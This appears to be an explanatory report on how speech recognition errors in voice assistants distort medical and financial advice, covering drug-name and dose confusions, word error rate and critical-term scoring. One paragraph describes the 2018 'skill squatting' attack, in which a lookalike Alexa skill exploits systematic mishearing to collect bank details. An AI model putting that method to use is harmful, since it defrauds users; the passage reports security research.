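# Speech Recognition Errors in High-Stakes Advice from Voice Assistants

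## How spoken questions become advice, and how recognition errors are counted

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken questions and carries out spoken requests. Examples include Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and the voice mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Before an assistant can answer, it has to identify the words the person said. A speech recognition error is a mismatch between the words someone spoke and the words the software recognized. Most of these errors waste a few seconds and cause some irritation, but when the question is about a medicine, a sum of money or an emergency, a single wrong word can make the answer dangerous.

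More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). OpenAI also reports that over 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026) and that over 200 million a month ask it about budgets, investments and similar topics (*A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT*, 2026). The health and finance figures include both typed and spoken questions, and none of the three announcements gives a number for health or money questions asked aloud.

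Other companies publish less. Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah of Microsoft report in *Health Check* that health is the subject people raise most often with Copilot on mobile phones. Amazon advertises that Alexa+ can converse on "virtually any topic", and Apple (2026) uses the same phrase to describe the web questions its new Siri AI can answer. Google's Gemini Live, which Wankhede (2026) compares with ChatGPT's voice mode in *Gemini Live vs. ChatGPT Voice*, is also a general-purpose assistant. People can therefore ask about medication using an assistant that was not designed for medical use.

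### From the microphone to the reply

Suppose someone asks a voice assistant, "Can I take fifteen milligrams of hydroxyzine with my other tablets?" Most commercial systems process the question in a cascade. A speech recognizer (also called ASR, for automatic speech recognition) turns the recording into text, and a large language model then receives only that text. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, with a third model to turn the written reply back into speech. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the cascade as still the mainstream choice for products, because developers can explain and debug it more easily than a single model that does everything.

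The microphone delivers a stream of numbers, commonly 16,000 a second, which the recognizer cuts into short slices. In Parakeet, the recognizer that Peng and colleagues used, a slice lasts 80 milliseconds, so a four-second question becomes 50 slices. One part of the network, the encoder, turns each slice into a list of numbers that summarises the sound. The decoder then picks a text fragment from a vocabulary of 1,024, predicts how many slices it takes up (zero to four), moves ahead by that many and picks again. Each choice depends on both the sound and the text so far, which is one reason the recognizer may get a rare word like "hydroxyzine" wrong.

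*Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) describes an entry to a speech-processing competition. In the cascade version of the system, the developers replaced the field for audio with the word "Transcript:" followed by the recognizer's text, which is what the language model receives. Hesitations and half-swallowed syllables are lost in that step, so if the transcript names the wrong drug, the model receives a clear question about the wrong drug.

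The model then writes a reply for the assistant to speak, or it makes a tool call, which is a command to another program. For the hydroxyzine question, a useful tool call would fetch the person's medication list. ChatGPT can consult this list for users who have connected their medical records and given permission. Other tool calls change something in the world. Kayser (2026) reported in November, in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, that Amazon Connect Health, which answers patients' phone calls for clinics, can now handle whole phone calls by itself, including prescription requests.

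### Models that take in the sound itself

An audio-language model works from the sound instead of a transcript. The encoder's output goes directly to the language model, which can answer in text or, in some products, in speech. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's original cascade with a single model of this type in Advanced Voice Mode. It said the cascade's replies were slow and stilted, and that "information could be lost across models".

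The newest products combine the two designs. GPT‑Live, which has powered ChatGPT Voice since July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time but passes harder work to another model. The version for outside developers can send reasoning and tool calls to a backend text model such as GPT‑6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). In such a setup, the model that checks whether two drugs are safe together does not receive the patient's audio. If the front model misrecognizes "hydroxyzine", the backend presumably receives the error as ordinary text, much as it would in a cascade.

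Evidence conflicts on whether direct access to the sound protects the words that matter. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) compared an audio-language model with a cascade built on roughly the same language model, using spoken Korean questions about a written passage. Answers were scored by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. The audio model scored higher throughout, with 0.85 against the cascade's 0.81 on clean recordings and 0.63 against 0.52 in the loudest noise. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found nearly the opposite with other models. Cascades did better than audio-language models in background noise, and one audio model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like a cascade even though it had no separate transcript. Each comparison included too few models to settle the question for audio-language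 models as a class.

*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples from noisy recordings in which a recognizer garbled the important words but an audio model still worked out the request. In another example, the audio model identified the type of request and the intended action but replaced "rap" with "rock", while the cascade had a correct transcript and got the genre right. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often such errors occur. The genre error may still matter to developers of medical or financial assistants, because a drug name could be swapped in the same way, and a pure audio model produces no intermediate text in which they could find the mistake.

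### Kinds of error, alternatives and confidence

Researchers sort transcript errors into three types. A substitution replaces one word with another, such as "fifteen" with "fifty". A deletion drops a word, and if that word is "not", the sentence's meaning is reversed. An insertion adds a word the speaker did not say. Some recognizers also invent whole phrases, often during silence or noise, that read as fluently as real speech. Researchers usually call these hallucinations and count them mostly as insertions.

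A recognizer can keep several candidate transcripts as it works and rank them at the end in an N-best list. In the running example, the first entry might contain "hydralazine" and the third the correct word, "hydroxyzine". A plain cascade forwards only the first entry, so the language model never receives the correct word. Some systems produce no list at all. Peng and colleagues, for example, ran Parakeet with greedy decoding, which keeps only the best fragment at each step.

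Many recognizers also attach a confidence score to each word, which is the recognizer's own estimate that the word is right. The baseline score that Peng and colleagues tested looks at how the decoder spread its probability over the whole vocabulary. The score is 1 if a single fragment took all the probability and 0 if every fragment was equally likely. A word's score is the average over its *M* fragments:

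C(word) = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_M) / M

The system flags any word whose score falls below a chosen threshold. Averaging the scores of a word's fragments can hide a low score for one of them. Suppose the recognizer writes "hydralazine" as *hydr*, *ala* and *zine*, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. The word's average is fairly high, at 0.8, but the low score is for *ala*, the only fragment that distinguishes hydralazine from hydroxyzine.

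Peng and colleagues raise two more objections to relying on these scores. First, the scores may be miscalibrated, so that words scored 0.9 are right much more or much less than 90% of the time. Second, deletions get no score, because when the decoder skips a stretch of speech, the transcript contains no word to score. If the decoder drops a "not", every remaining word in the sentence can still have high confidence.

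### Word error rate

The standard summary of a recognizer's accuracy is the word error rate, or WER. An evaluator lines up the transcript with a correct written version of what the person said, finds the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other, and divides by the length of the correct version:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words spoken. Insertions add to the numerator but not to N, so the rate can exceed 100%. If someone says "stop" and the transcript reads "stop at the shop", the three insertions give a WER of 3/1, or 300%. Evaluators normally remove capitals and punctuation first and agree on one way to write numbers, so that "15" does not count as an error for "fifteen".

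The hydroxyzine question has 11 words. Here are two transcripts of it, both invented for illustration:

| Transcript | Substitutions | WER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can I take fifteen milligrams of hydroxyzine with **the** other **tablet** | "the" for "my", "tablet" for "tablets" | 2/11 = 18% |
| Can I take **fifty** milligrams of **hydralazine** with my other tablets | "fifty" for "fifteen", "hydralazine" for "hydroxyzine" | 2/11 = 18% |

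The first transcript is slightly clumsy but still asks about the right drug at the right dose. The second asks about a different drug, with more than three times as many milligrams. Word error rate (WER) weights every word equally, so both transcripts get the same score.

For some languages, evaluators apply the same formula to characters instead of words and report a character error rate (CER). Jung and Choi chose CER for Korean, where word boundaries are often unclear. A written Korean character stands for a syllable, which may have a meaning by itself. In one of their examples, a single wrong character turned a question about the Qing dynasty's calendar into one about the "first" dynasty's calendar.

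Jung and Choi collected 1,206 transcripts that were wrong by exactly one character. The error fell in a content word in 88% of them and in a grammatical particle in the rest. A mid-sized language model gave exactly the right answer for 53% of these transcripts, compared with 73% on the full test when it had error-free text. The two percentages come from different sets of questions, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much a one-character error lowers accuracy. The speech was synthetic, and the study excluded every question containing digits, so it has little bearing on doses or prices.

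In the English hydroxyzine example, character error rate (CER) would not reliably show which transcript is more dangerous. The question has 56 letters, excluding spaces. The harmless transcript differs from it by four letter edits (a CER of 7%) and the dangerous one by six (11%). The dangerous transcript scores worse only because of how the words happen to be spelled. If the harmless transcript had read "those additional" instead of "my other", it would have scored worse than the one with the wrong drug.

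### What makes a wrong word dangerous

Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine. Doctors prescribe it for itching and anxiety and as a sedative around surgery, according to the *Hydroxyzine* page on MedlinePlus, the US government's health information service. Hydralazine treats high blood pressure. It works by relaxing the blood vessels, according to HealthLink BC, a Canadian provincial health service.

Pharmacists have confused hydroxyzine and hydralazine for decades. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which collects reports of medication errors, lists some reasons in *One drug pair name that often results in confusion*. The names begin with the same four letters, and both drugs come in strengths of 10, 25, 50 and 100 milligrams. So "fifty milligrams of hydralazine" describes an ordinary tablet. It arguably reads more naturally than what the speaker actually said, because the speaker gave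 the dose as fifteen milligrams, which is not one of those strengths. This error is a plausible substitution, meaning that the wrong word also makes sense in the sentence. A language model could more easily have detected an error like "hydraulic scene", which makes no sense there.

"Fifteen" and "hydroxyzine" are the critical terms in the question, meaning words or values that could change the advice or the action if misrecognized. In other requests, the critical term may be a ticker symbol (the short code for a company's shares), a sum, a street address or the word "not". In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, Hussein (2026) describes a similar idea, "clinically consequential speech", and argues that a good average should not make up for a critical failure. In Hussein's hypothetical case, a Somali-language assistant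 that follows up with patients after surgery misses a warning sign, and that alone could block its deployment. Hussein presents the framework as an untested proposal.

Advice is high-stakes when a wrong answer could do serious harm that is hard to undo, and the user is unlikely to notice the mistake before acting on it. *Lookalike Drug Names Lead to Decades of Confusion* (Pharmacy Times, 2020) describes two pharmacy errors, one noticed sooner than the other, in which patients prescribed hydroxyzine received hydralazine, a blood pressure drug. One patient, a young man with anxiety, had a headache, numb limbs and shortness of breath within two hours. He took the bottle to an emergency department, where staff questioned why someone with anxiety had a blood pressure drug. The other patient, a man with a poison ivy rash, took hydralazine for a week. He kept itching, his doctor prescribed a higher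 dose of hydroxyzine, and nobody noticed the error until his wife saw that the new tablets looked different from the old ones.

When a voice assistant mishears a drug name, it can cause harm even if the person has the right medicine, because the advice is for a different drug. For example, if the assistant hears "hydroxyzine" as "hydralazine", its answer would probably leave out hydroxyzine's warnings. According to MedlinePlus, hydroxyzine causes drowsiness, older adults should not usually take it, and people with a heart-rhythm problem called a prolonged QT interval will probably have to avoid it.

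The harm from a recognition error also depends on who acts on the answer. ChatGPT's finance feature can read balances and transactions but cannot change the accounts, so a misheard sum causes harm only if the user follows the advice. An agent that files prescription requests, however, may act before anyone checks them. A spoken reply can also be hard to check, even for a careful listener. For example, "Yes, that's a usual dose, and it should be fine with your other tablets" contains neither of the misheard words.

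## Why names, medicines and amounts are misheard, and how often

Recognizers get drug names and company names wrong more often than everyday words, mainly because those names are rare. People mumble the ends of names and talk over the television, so the sound alone seldom identifies every word of a question, and a recognizer has to rely partly on what people usually say. This works for "Can I take it with food?" but fails for a medicine that hardly appears in the recordings and text the recognizer learned from. Numbers are misheard for a different reason. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound similar, both are common, and either usually makes sense in the sentence.

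### How a common word beats the right one

Older recognizers made this trade-off with an explicit formula, a form of Bayes' rule:

P(W|X) ∝ P(X|W) × P(W)

Here *X* is the recorded sound and *W* is one candidate for the words. P(X|W) measures how well *W* fits the sound, as the probability of this recording if the person had said *W*. P(W) is how probable the words are before the recognizer processes any sound, and engineers estimated it by counting words in large collections of text. The product of the two is proportional to P(W|X), the probability that the person said *W* given the recording. The full rule also divides by the probability of the recording, which is the same for every candidate and so doesn't change the ranking.

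Suppose someone asks what they can take for pain after a gastrectomy, an operation to remove part or all of the stomach. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* that Dragon Medical One, a medical dictation product, wrote "vasectomy" when the speaker said "sleeve gastrectomy". The invented numbers below show how that can happen, assuming these are the only two candidates.

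| Candidate | Fit to the sound | How expected | Product | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gastrectomy | 0.010 | 1 in a million | 10 billionths | 25% |
| vasectomy | 0.001 | 30 in a million | 30 billionths | 75% |

The recording fits the correct word, "gastrectomy", ten times better than "vasectomy", but "vasectomy" is thirty times as common, so the recognizer favors it by three to one. The recognizer chooses a rare word only when the word's advantage in sound is larger than its disadvantage in frequency. In surgeons' dictation, "vasectomy" might be only twice as common, and a recognizer trained on that speech would give "gastrectomy" a probability of 83% from the same recording. If noise from a fan cut the tenfold advantage in sound to a twofold one, even the surgical recognizer would give each word a probability of 50%.

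Most neural recognizers don't compute the two factors separately. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the recognizer predicts the right text from many hours of recordings. It learns both what words sound like and which words tend to follow which. Parakeet's decoder, described earlier, is one example. A developer can't look up P(W) for a drug name in such a network, but the errors look much like those the formula would predict.

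The tests by O'Kane and colleagues are good evidence of this. Five of their eight systems made more errors on clinical terms than on other words, and the wrong words were often similar-sounding ones that are more common in general language. With OpenAI's Whisper, the median error rate was 21.5% on clinical terms and 12.7% on the rest. Dragon Medical One, which its makers trained on healthcare vocabulary, had the opposite pattern, with 10.7% on clinical terms and 14.6% on the rest. Training had apparently shifted the balance towards medical words but had not removed the problem, since the "vasectomy" error came from the same product.

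Noise also has roughly the effect the formula predicts. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared dictation systems on English messages and found that all of them wrote names correctly less often than other words. Deepgram's recognizer had the largest gap, at 9.7 percentage points, and the only one that was still statistically clear after correcting for 13 comparisons. Much of the gap came from messages that people whispered or recorded with a fan on. In quiet recordings, no system had a clear gap. Names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words, so even Deepgram's gap added only about 0.2 points to its word error rate.

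### Sound-alike drugs, "fifteen" and "fifty", and spelled letters

Some pairs of medical words differ in only one unstressed syllable. One product that O'Kane and colleagues tested changed "hypothyroidism" to "hyperthyroidism", which changes the diagnosis from an underactive thyroid to an overactive one. Hydroxyzine and hydralazine sound slightly less alike, but the same question can make sense with either name.

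Speech recognition can replace a drug name with one that sounds very different. Dragon Medical One transcribed "esomeprazole 40 mg" as "Xarelto 40 mg", replacing a drug for stomach acid with a blood thinner. Both are drug names that fit before "40 mg", but they have little else in common. A safety check that looks only for known sound-alike pairs would probably miss this error.

"Fifteen" and "fifty" start with the same syllable and differ only in their endings. Said alone, they also differ in stress, but in a phrase such as "fifteen milligrams" English speakers tend to move the stress in "fifteen" to the first syllable, and the final *n* can blend into the *m* that follows. O'Kane and colleagues note that the surrounding words give little indication of which number is right, so the recognizer has to depend on the sound.

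Context can also make a recognizer choose the wrong number. Suppose someone says "fifteen milligrams of hydroxyzine", and the sound alone favours "fifteen" over "fifty" by four to one. If both numbers were equally expected, "fifteen" would have a probability of 80%. But hydroxyzine comes in 50-milligram tablets, not 15-milligram ones. If "fifty" is five times as common before the drug's name, the probability of "fifteen" falls to 4/9, or 44%, and the recognizer writes the wrong dose. These ratios are invented too, but the example shows why more medical training data won't necessarily prevent dose errors.

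People often spell a name or read out a code to make sure it is heard correctly, but spelling removes most of the help a recognizer gets from context. Soniox's *Alphanumerics in speech recognition*, an explainer from a company that sells speech recognition, points out that in a code any symbol can follow any other, and that the spoken forms are short and easy to confuse. In American English, the names of B, C, D, E, G, P, T, V and Z all rhyme.

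*End-to-End Neural Systems for Automatic Children Speech Recognition* (2021) lists the most frequent confusions in recordings of children's speech. One recognizer transcribed "v" as "b" 230 times and "z" as "c" 145 times. It also replaced letters with common words, transcribing "r" as "are" 173 times and "q" as "you" 145 times. Because the speakers were children and the recognizers are old, the counts are a better guide to which letters get confused than to how often this would happen now.

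Attackers can exploit mishearings like these because a recognizer tends to repeat the same mistakes. Outside developers can publish Alexa programs called skills, which people open by saying the skill's name. From April 2017, people could open a skill without installing it first. If a bank's skill were called "Coral Bank" and Alexa regularly heard "coral" as "choral", an attacker could publish a skill called "Choral Bank", and Alexa would open it for customers who had clearly said the right name. The fake skill could then ask for their account details. Security researchers described this attack in 2018 as "skill squatting". To find errors that attackers could use, they played recorded speech to Alexa and collected its transcripts.

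### How spoken numbers become digits

When someone says "two hundred and fifty", the transcript usually reads "250". Some recognizers produce the digits directly, and others pass the words to a second program that converts them, a step called inverse text normalization. The conversion can fail even if the recognizer got every word right. For example, "two fifty" might mean 250 milligrams, $2.50 or 2:50 p.m.

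Numbers also lack the redundancy of ordinary words. If a recognizer drops a syllable from "medication", the result looks odd, but dropping part of a number usually leaves another number. O'Kane and colleagues found "150 minutes" of exercise a week transcribed as "15 minutes", and "60%" as "6%". *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) examined whether voice agents understood an offer of "dieciocho mil quinientos" (18,500) correctly or as 18,000, the amount left if the last word is lost. The researcher judged this by reading each reply.

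In *SpeakPay* (2026), a study of spoken payments in Nepali, the most common error was an extra or missing zero, so that 5,000 became 50,000 and 650,000 became 65,000. The recognizer also sometimes put a 5 in front of an amount, turning 800 into 5,800. The researchers suspect that it confused *rupaiya*, the word for rupees, with *paanch*, the word for five. The recognizer made these errors after they had adapted it to financial speech, which raised the share of numerals it got exactly right from 0% to 73.9%. It still got exactly one numeral wrong in 25 of the 60 test recordings.

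A number spoken alone gives the recognizer even less context. *Digits micro-model for accurate and secure transactions* (2024) gives examples of general-purpose recognizers writing "fine" for "nine", "well" for "twelve" and "too" for "two". The same kind of error could occur when an assistant asks how many tablets a person took and they reply "nine". Current recognizers may do better, but tests built on long dictated passages largely leave out such short answers, which are common in conversation.

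*Preference-ASR* (Koluguri, Meister and colleagues, 2026) reports that test sets write numbers differently, and that the software that standardises transcripts before scoring often erases the differences. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) converts number words to digits but leaves units alone, so "500 milligrams" in a transcript counts as an error if the reference has "500 mg". It is therefore worth checking what counts as an error in a published error rate for doses.

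One alternative is to compare values instead of words. *The TTS-STT Flywheel* (2026), which covers Indian languages, treats "5 lakh" and "five hundred thousand" as equal, since a lakh is 100,000. It accepts any amount within 0.5% of the correct one. For 500,000 rupees, that allows an error of 2,500 rupees, which may be fine for comparing recognizers but is too loose for a bank transfer.

### How often recognizers get medicines wrong

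In *Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?*, Palanica, Thommandram and colleagues (2019) tested whether Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri could recognize the names of the 50 most dispensed drugs in the United States. They recorded 46 people saying each drug's brand and generic names, then played the recordings to each assistant.

| Assistant (2019) | Brand names | Generic names | Generic names, fully correct pronunciations only |
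| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Assistant | 91.8% | 84.3% | 95.5% |
| Siri | 58.5% | 51.2% | 73.7% |
| Alexa | 54.6% | 45.5% | 66.7% |

Pronunciation was a large part of the problem. Participants pronounced only 56% of the generic names fully correctly, compared with 90% of the brand names. Among fully correct pronunciations, all three assistants did better on generic names than on brand names, possibly because brand names are more likely to sound like ordinary words. "Singulair", an asthma medicine, sounds like "singular", so an assistant can only choose between them by which word is more expected.

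Alexa in particular sometimes split a medicine's name into several words when the speaker paused between syllables, so that "atorvastatin" became "a tour of staten" and "meloxicam" became "my lock's a cam". A language model has a fair chance of detecting that "a tour of staten" is not a medicine, so errors like these are less dangerous than they look. Siri was 8 percentage points less accurate for the 12 participants with foreign accents and Alexa was 11 points less accurate, while Google Assistant's accuracy did not differ significantly.

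Palanica and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often pharmacies dispense a drug and how often the assistants recognized its name. This seems to be only weak evidence against the explanation from word frequency. All 50 drugs were among the most common in the country, so the result reveals little about rare ones, and pharmacy sales are only a rough guide to how often a name appears in a recognizer's training data.

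All three assistants have changed a lot since 2019, so their scores from that year are out of date. The newest measurements come mostly from software that transcribes for doctors and nurses. *MedAstra* (2026) reports that raw transcripts had 71.6% of the terms right on a test of easily confused medical terms, and that recall on rare terms was only 58.9%. The test concentrates on hard cases, so error rates in everyday questions should be lower. The lower score on rare terms is what we would expect if the frequency account is right.

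Behling measured errors on medical terms separately, using a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. One of the two sets of recordings contains accented English with real drug names, and the other contains mock consultations with a family doctor.

| Recognizer | Accented speech: all words | Accented speech: medical terms | Consultations: all words | Consultations: medical terms |
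| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshine base | 22.3% | 30.6% | 20.2% | 25.2% |
| Moonshine base, compressed | 24.1% | 34.4% | 22.7% | 26.9% |
| Whisper base.en | 23.0% | 30.8% | 19.1% | 23.4% |
| MedASR | 17.9% | 18.6% | 42.8% | 24.5% |

The three general-purpose versions had error rates 4 to 10 percentage points higher on medical terms than on words overall. Because they are small models and better ones exist, this gap is more informative than the error rates themselves. MedASR, a model for doctors' dictation, was much better on medical terms in the accented recordings. In the consultations it got 42.8% of all words wrong, so a developer who looked only at word error rate would have rejected it for that use, even though its error rate on medical terms, the words that matter most, was about the same as the others'.

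O'Kane and colleagues provide the most recent evidence on doses. One speaker read 100 surgical case reports aloud in a controlled setting, and eight systems transcribed them. Two reviewers then marked the errors that changed the clinical meaning in a way a reader could easily miss. Of these 849 errors, about 112 (13%) involved drugs or doses. The reviewers judged 53 of the 849 potentially severe or fatal, including 21 of the drug and dose errors. By those figures, nearly one in five drug or dose errors was judged this serious, compared with about one in 23 of the others.

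In one case, Whisper wrote "fentanyl 15mg" when the speaker had said "fentanyl 50 micrograms". Fentanyl is a powerful opioid, and the transcript gives 300 times the spoken dose. A language model or a pharmacist would probably flag it. In another case, 300 mg of aspirin became 75 mg. Doctors prescribe both doses, for different purposes, so nothing in the transcript would look wrong. O'Kane and colleagues count the severe errors but don't say what share of all spoken doses the systems got wrong. Calculating a critical-term error rate would require the total number of spoken doses.

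Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, found a similar pattern in 12 simulated consultations transcribed by Google's NotebookLM. Medical terms accounted for 15% of the word errors but 42% of the errors that changed the meaning. The misheard words included atorvastatin and lisinopril, two very common heart medicines. Telling the model which medical terms to expect made no difference, though the transcripts date from mid-2025 and newer models may respond better. All 12 consultations followed the same scenario.

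*Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of speech recognition in clinical records. Recurring errors included misheard medication names, numbers and abbreviations. In one study, the recognizers almost never transcribed "metoprolol succinate", a blood pressure drug, correctly. In others, "none" was transcribed as "one", and two commercial systems missed or distorted more than 90% of sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which patients often use to answer yes or no. A few studies found that recognizers handled names, numbers and medications well and mostly missed short replies.

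The studies differ too much for Atiku and colleagues to give an overall error rate for drug names. Their general error rates also call for caution. They list 71% as the word error rate for emergency department notes, but according to their introduction, 71% is the share of those notes that contained at least one error. The rate of 97% to 98% for nursing records also looks doubtful, since it would mean that almost every word was wrong. The rate of 7.4% for dictated notes is more credible. It refers to raw transcripts from a leading medical product, and the comparable rate for professional transcription was 0.4%.

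### From a company name to a ticker symbol

When someone asks a voice assistant to buy shares, the recognizer transcribes the company's name, and a program searches a list of securities for that name and returns a ticker symbol. The assistant uses the ticker to fetch a price or place an order. The search can fail even when the transcript is perfect. For example, Alphabet, Google's parent company, has two tickers, GOOGL for shares with votes and GOOG for shares without, so the assistant has to pick one or ask the user.

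If the name is wrong, the search may find nothing or find another company. *Contextual Earnings-22* (Durmus, Cen and colleagues, 2026) collected 760 short clips from companies' earnings calls with analysts, rich in the names of people, companies and products. One recognizer changed Sify, an Indian technology company, to "SIFI", a common banking abbreviation for a systemically important financial institution. Others turned Exane, a French broker, into "Ray Sain" and "Rex Hain". A search for "Rex Hain" would probably fail obviously, but "SIFI" looks like a financial term.

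Saying a stock's ticker avoids the search by company name, but the recognizer can confuse letters that sound alike. On the New York Stock Exchange, V is Visa and B is Barrick Mining, a gold producer, so an assistant that mistakes one letter for the other still gets a valid ticker, but for the wrong company. There seems to be no published study of how often recognizers get spoken tickers wrong.

People confuse tickers even without speech recognition. MCI Communications, a large American telephone company, traded under the ticker MCIC, while the ticker MCI belonged to an investment fund, Massmutual Corporate Investors. *Massively Confused Investors Making Conspicuously Ignorant Choices (MCI–MCIC)* (Rashes, 2001) found that the two securities' returns, trading volumes and volatility were correlated over short periods. Price distortions tended to disappear within several days. The most natural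 explanation is that some investors traded the wrong security, although the correlation can't show how many did. With a voice assistant, an investor could make the same mistake even after saying the right name, if the assistant misheard it.

Earnings calls offer some evidence of how well recognizers handle financial speech. *Earnings-21* (2021) tested seven recognizers on 39 hours of calls and found poor accuracy for some categories of names and values. Five years later, Durmus and colleagues still found errors in names, which they argued are hidden by the overall word error rate. When they gave each of six systems a list of relevant names, all six recognized those names better, but the overall word error rate barely changed for some systems and rose for others.

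*Earnings25* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 498 hours of calls by large listed companies from late 2025. The best recognizer tested, Parakeet, had a word error rate of 6.1%, not counting differences in capitals, punctuation and number format. On calls by biotech and pharmaceutical companies, the rate was about 10%. Unfamiliar drug names may explain the higher rate, which would make them a problem for investors as well as patients, but the comparison rests on only two or three calls from each industry. The paper gives no separate error rates for company names or sums of money.

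### When "fifteen" becomes "fifty" in an order

Suppose someone says, "Buy fifteen shares at the market price", when shares cost $240 each. The order should cost 15 × $240 = $3,600. If the recognizer writes "fifty", the order costs 50 × $240 = $12,000. It will go through if the account has enough cash, since 50 is a normal number of shares to buy. If the price falls by 5% before the customer notices, the 35 unwanted shares will have lost 35 × $12 = $420, before any trading costs.

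The same error can be worse in a limit order, where the customer sets the highest price the broker may pay. Suppose the shares trade at $18 and the customer asks to buy 200 with a limit of fifteen dollars. The broker should wait until the price falls to $15. If the assistant transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the limit becomes $50 and the broker can buy at once, spending about $3,600 on shares that the customer wanted only if they became cheaper.

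### VoiceCodeBench and the problem of format

*VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether transcripts preserve exact values that other software will need. Its workplace scripts contain 1,482 invented values of 26 types, including sums of money, measurements, account numbers and email addresses. Eighty-five people read the scripts aloud, producing 300 recordings. Each recognizer received only the audio, with no list of expected values.

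Vals AI's *VoiceCodeBench* (2026), an independent run of the test from August 2026, covered 17 systems. On average, they correctly recovered plain numbers, dates, percentages, measurements and phone extensions 98% to 99% of the time. They got email addresses right only 62% of the time, postal addresses 57% and web addresses 46%. Errors in postal addresses matter in emergencies because an ambulance needs the exact street and house number.

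The 17 systems recognized sums of money slightly less accurately than plain numbers. Their average accuracy was about 95%, and individual systems ranged from 85% to 100%. For sequences that people spelled out letter by letter, accuracy ranged from 80% to 98%. The differences between systems are large enough to matter when choosing a recognizer for payments, although the test contains only 75 sums of money.

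Small marks matter when they are part of the value. Baumgartner and colleagues count "212 555 0104" as correct without hyphens because a program can still dial the number. But a missing dot or underscore in an email address can send a message to a different person or to nobody. Transcribing "500 mg" as "500 micrograms" also rightly fails the test, because the two differ by a factor of a thousand.

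Some values also depend on exact spelling. In an example published by Vals AI, a recognizer changed "lakeroute" to "lakeroot" in a web address. The two sound the same from speakers who pronounce "route" like "root". The same recognizer turned the serial number SN-K8R-2001 into SN-KHR-2001, apparently mistaking "eight" for the letter H. A reader could correct either error from context in an ordinary sentence, but a program looking up a serial number can't.

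A recognizer can also hear a term correctly but write it in the wrong alphabet. In *Dictionary-Augmented Large Language Model Postprocessing for Bilingual Code-Switched Medical Speech Recognition* (Oh, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2026), four Korean nurses read out notes that mix Korean with English medical terms. The recognizer often wrote the English terms in Korean letters. A Korean nurse would understand most of them, but a program searching for an English drug name might find nothing. These spellings contributed to the character error rate of 23%, so that figure overstates how much the recognizer misheard.

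Word error rate is a poor guide to how well a system recovers exact values. Baumgartner and colleagues compared 19 systems and found that the one with the lowest word error rate, 4.3%, ranked only twelfth at recovering them. Across all 19, the rank correlation between word error rate and value recovery was −0.28. It would be −1 if systems with fewer word errors always recovered more values.

The 98% to 99% scores for numbers are best read as what current recognizers can do under good conditions, and they probably don't carry over to a worried person asking about a dose in a noisy kitchen. The speakers read prepared English text in a deliberate dictation style, and the organisers had them re-record any mistakes. The test also contains only 20 specialist terms, so it provides little evidence about drug names.

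A request is also more likely to contain an error when it includes several values. The best system in the Vals AI run recovered 91.4% of individual values, but it got every value right in only 67.7% of recordings, which contained about five values each. A question about whether two medicines are safe together may contain two drug names and two doses. If a recognizer gets each of the four right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), so nearly one such question in five would reach the language model with at least one drug name or dose wrong.

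## Scoring recognition errors by the harm they can do

Medical terms made up 2.7% of the words in the mock consultations that Behling used, so a recognizer could replace every medical term with a wrong word and add only 2.7 percentage points to its word error rate. A developer who wants a score that reflects harm therefore has to list the critical terms, count the errors in those alone, and ask experts what each error would change.

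### Counting errors in critical terms

The critical-term error rate is the number of critical terms the system gets wrong divided by the number spoken. The two transcripts of the hydroxyzine question had the same word error rate, but the clumsy one has a critical-term error rate of 0%, while the one with the wrong drug and dose has a rate of 100%.

The hard part is making the list, which Behling drew from Canadian drug databases and an American list of diagnoses. More than half of the entries are names of several words, and the software scores each name as a single unit. Otherwise a recognizer that turned "insulin glargine", a long-acting insulin, into "insulin lispro", a fast-acting one, would get half marks for the word "insulin". *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) applies the same rule, counting a name as right only if every word in it is right.

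If a term is missing from the list, the score leaves out errors in it without warning. Behling compared the list with the drugs that British Columbia's public drug plan covers and found that it contained 79% of the words in their generic names. The list also leaves out bare numbers, because otherwise every number in a conversation would count as a medical term. Mishearing "fifteen" as "fifty" would therefore normally leave the medical error rate unchanged, so anyone testing a medicines assistant would need to add doses to the list. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey, points out that scores limited to names and values can also miss errors in verbs. For example, if "stop taking the tablets" is transcribed as "start taking the tablets", every name and number is still right.

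Error rates from different term lists are not comparable. When Behling rescored the same transcripts using terms that a language-processing model had picked out, Moonshine's error rate on the accented recordings rose from 30.6% to 39.0%. Where the data were good enough to rank two recognizers, though, the two methods never ranked them in opposite orders.

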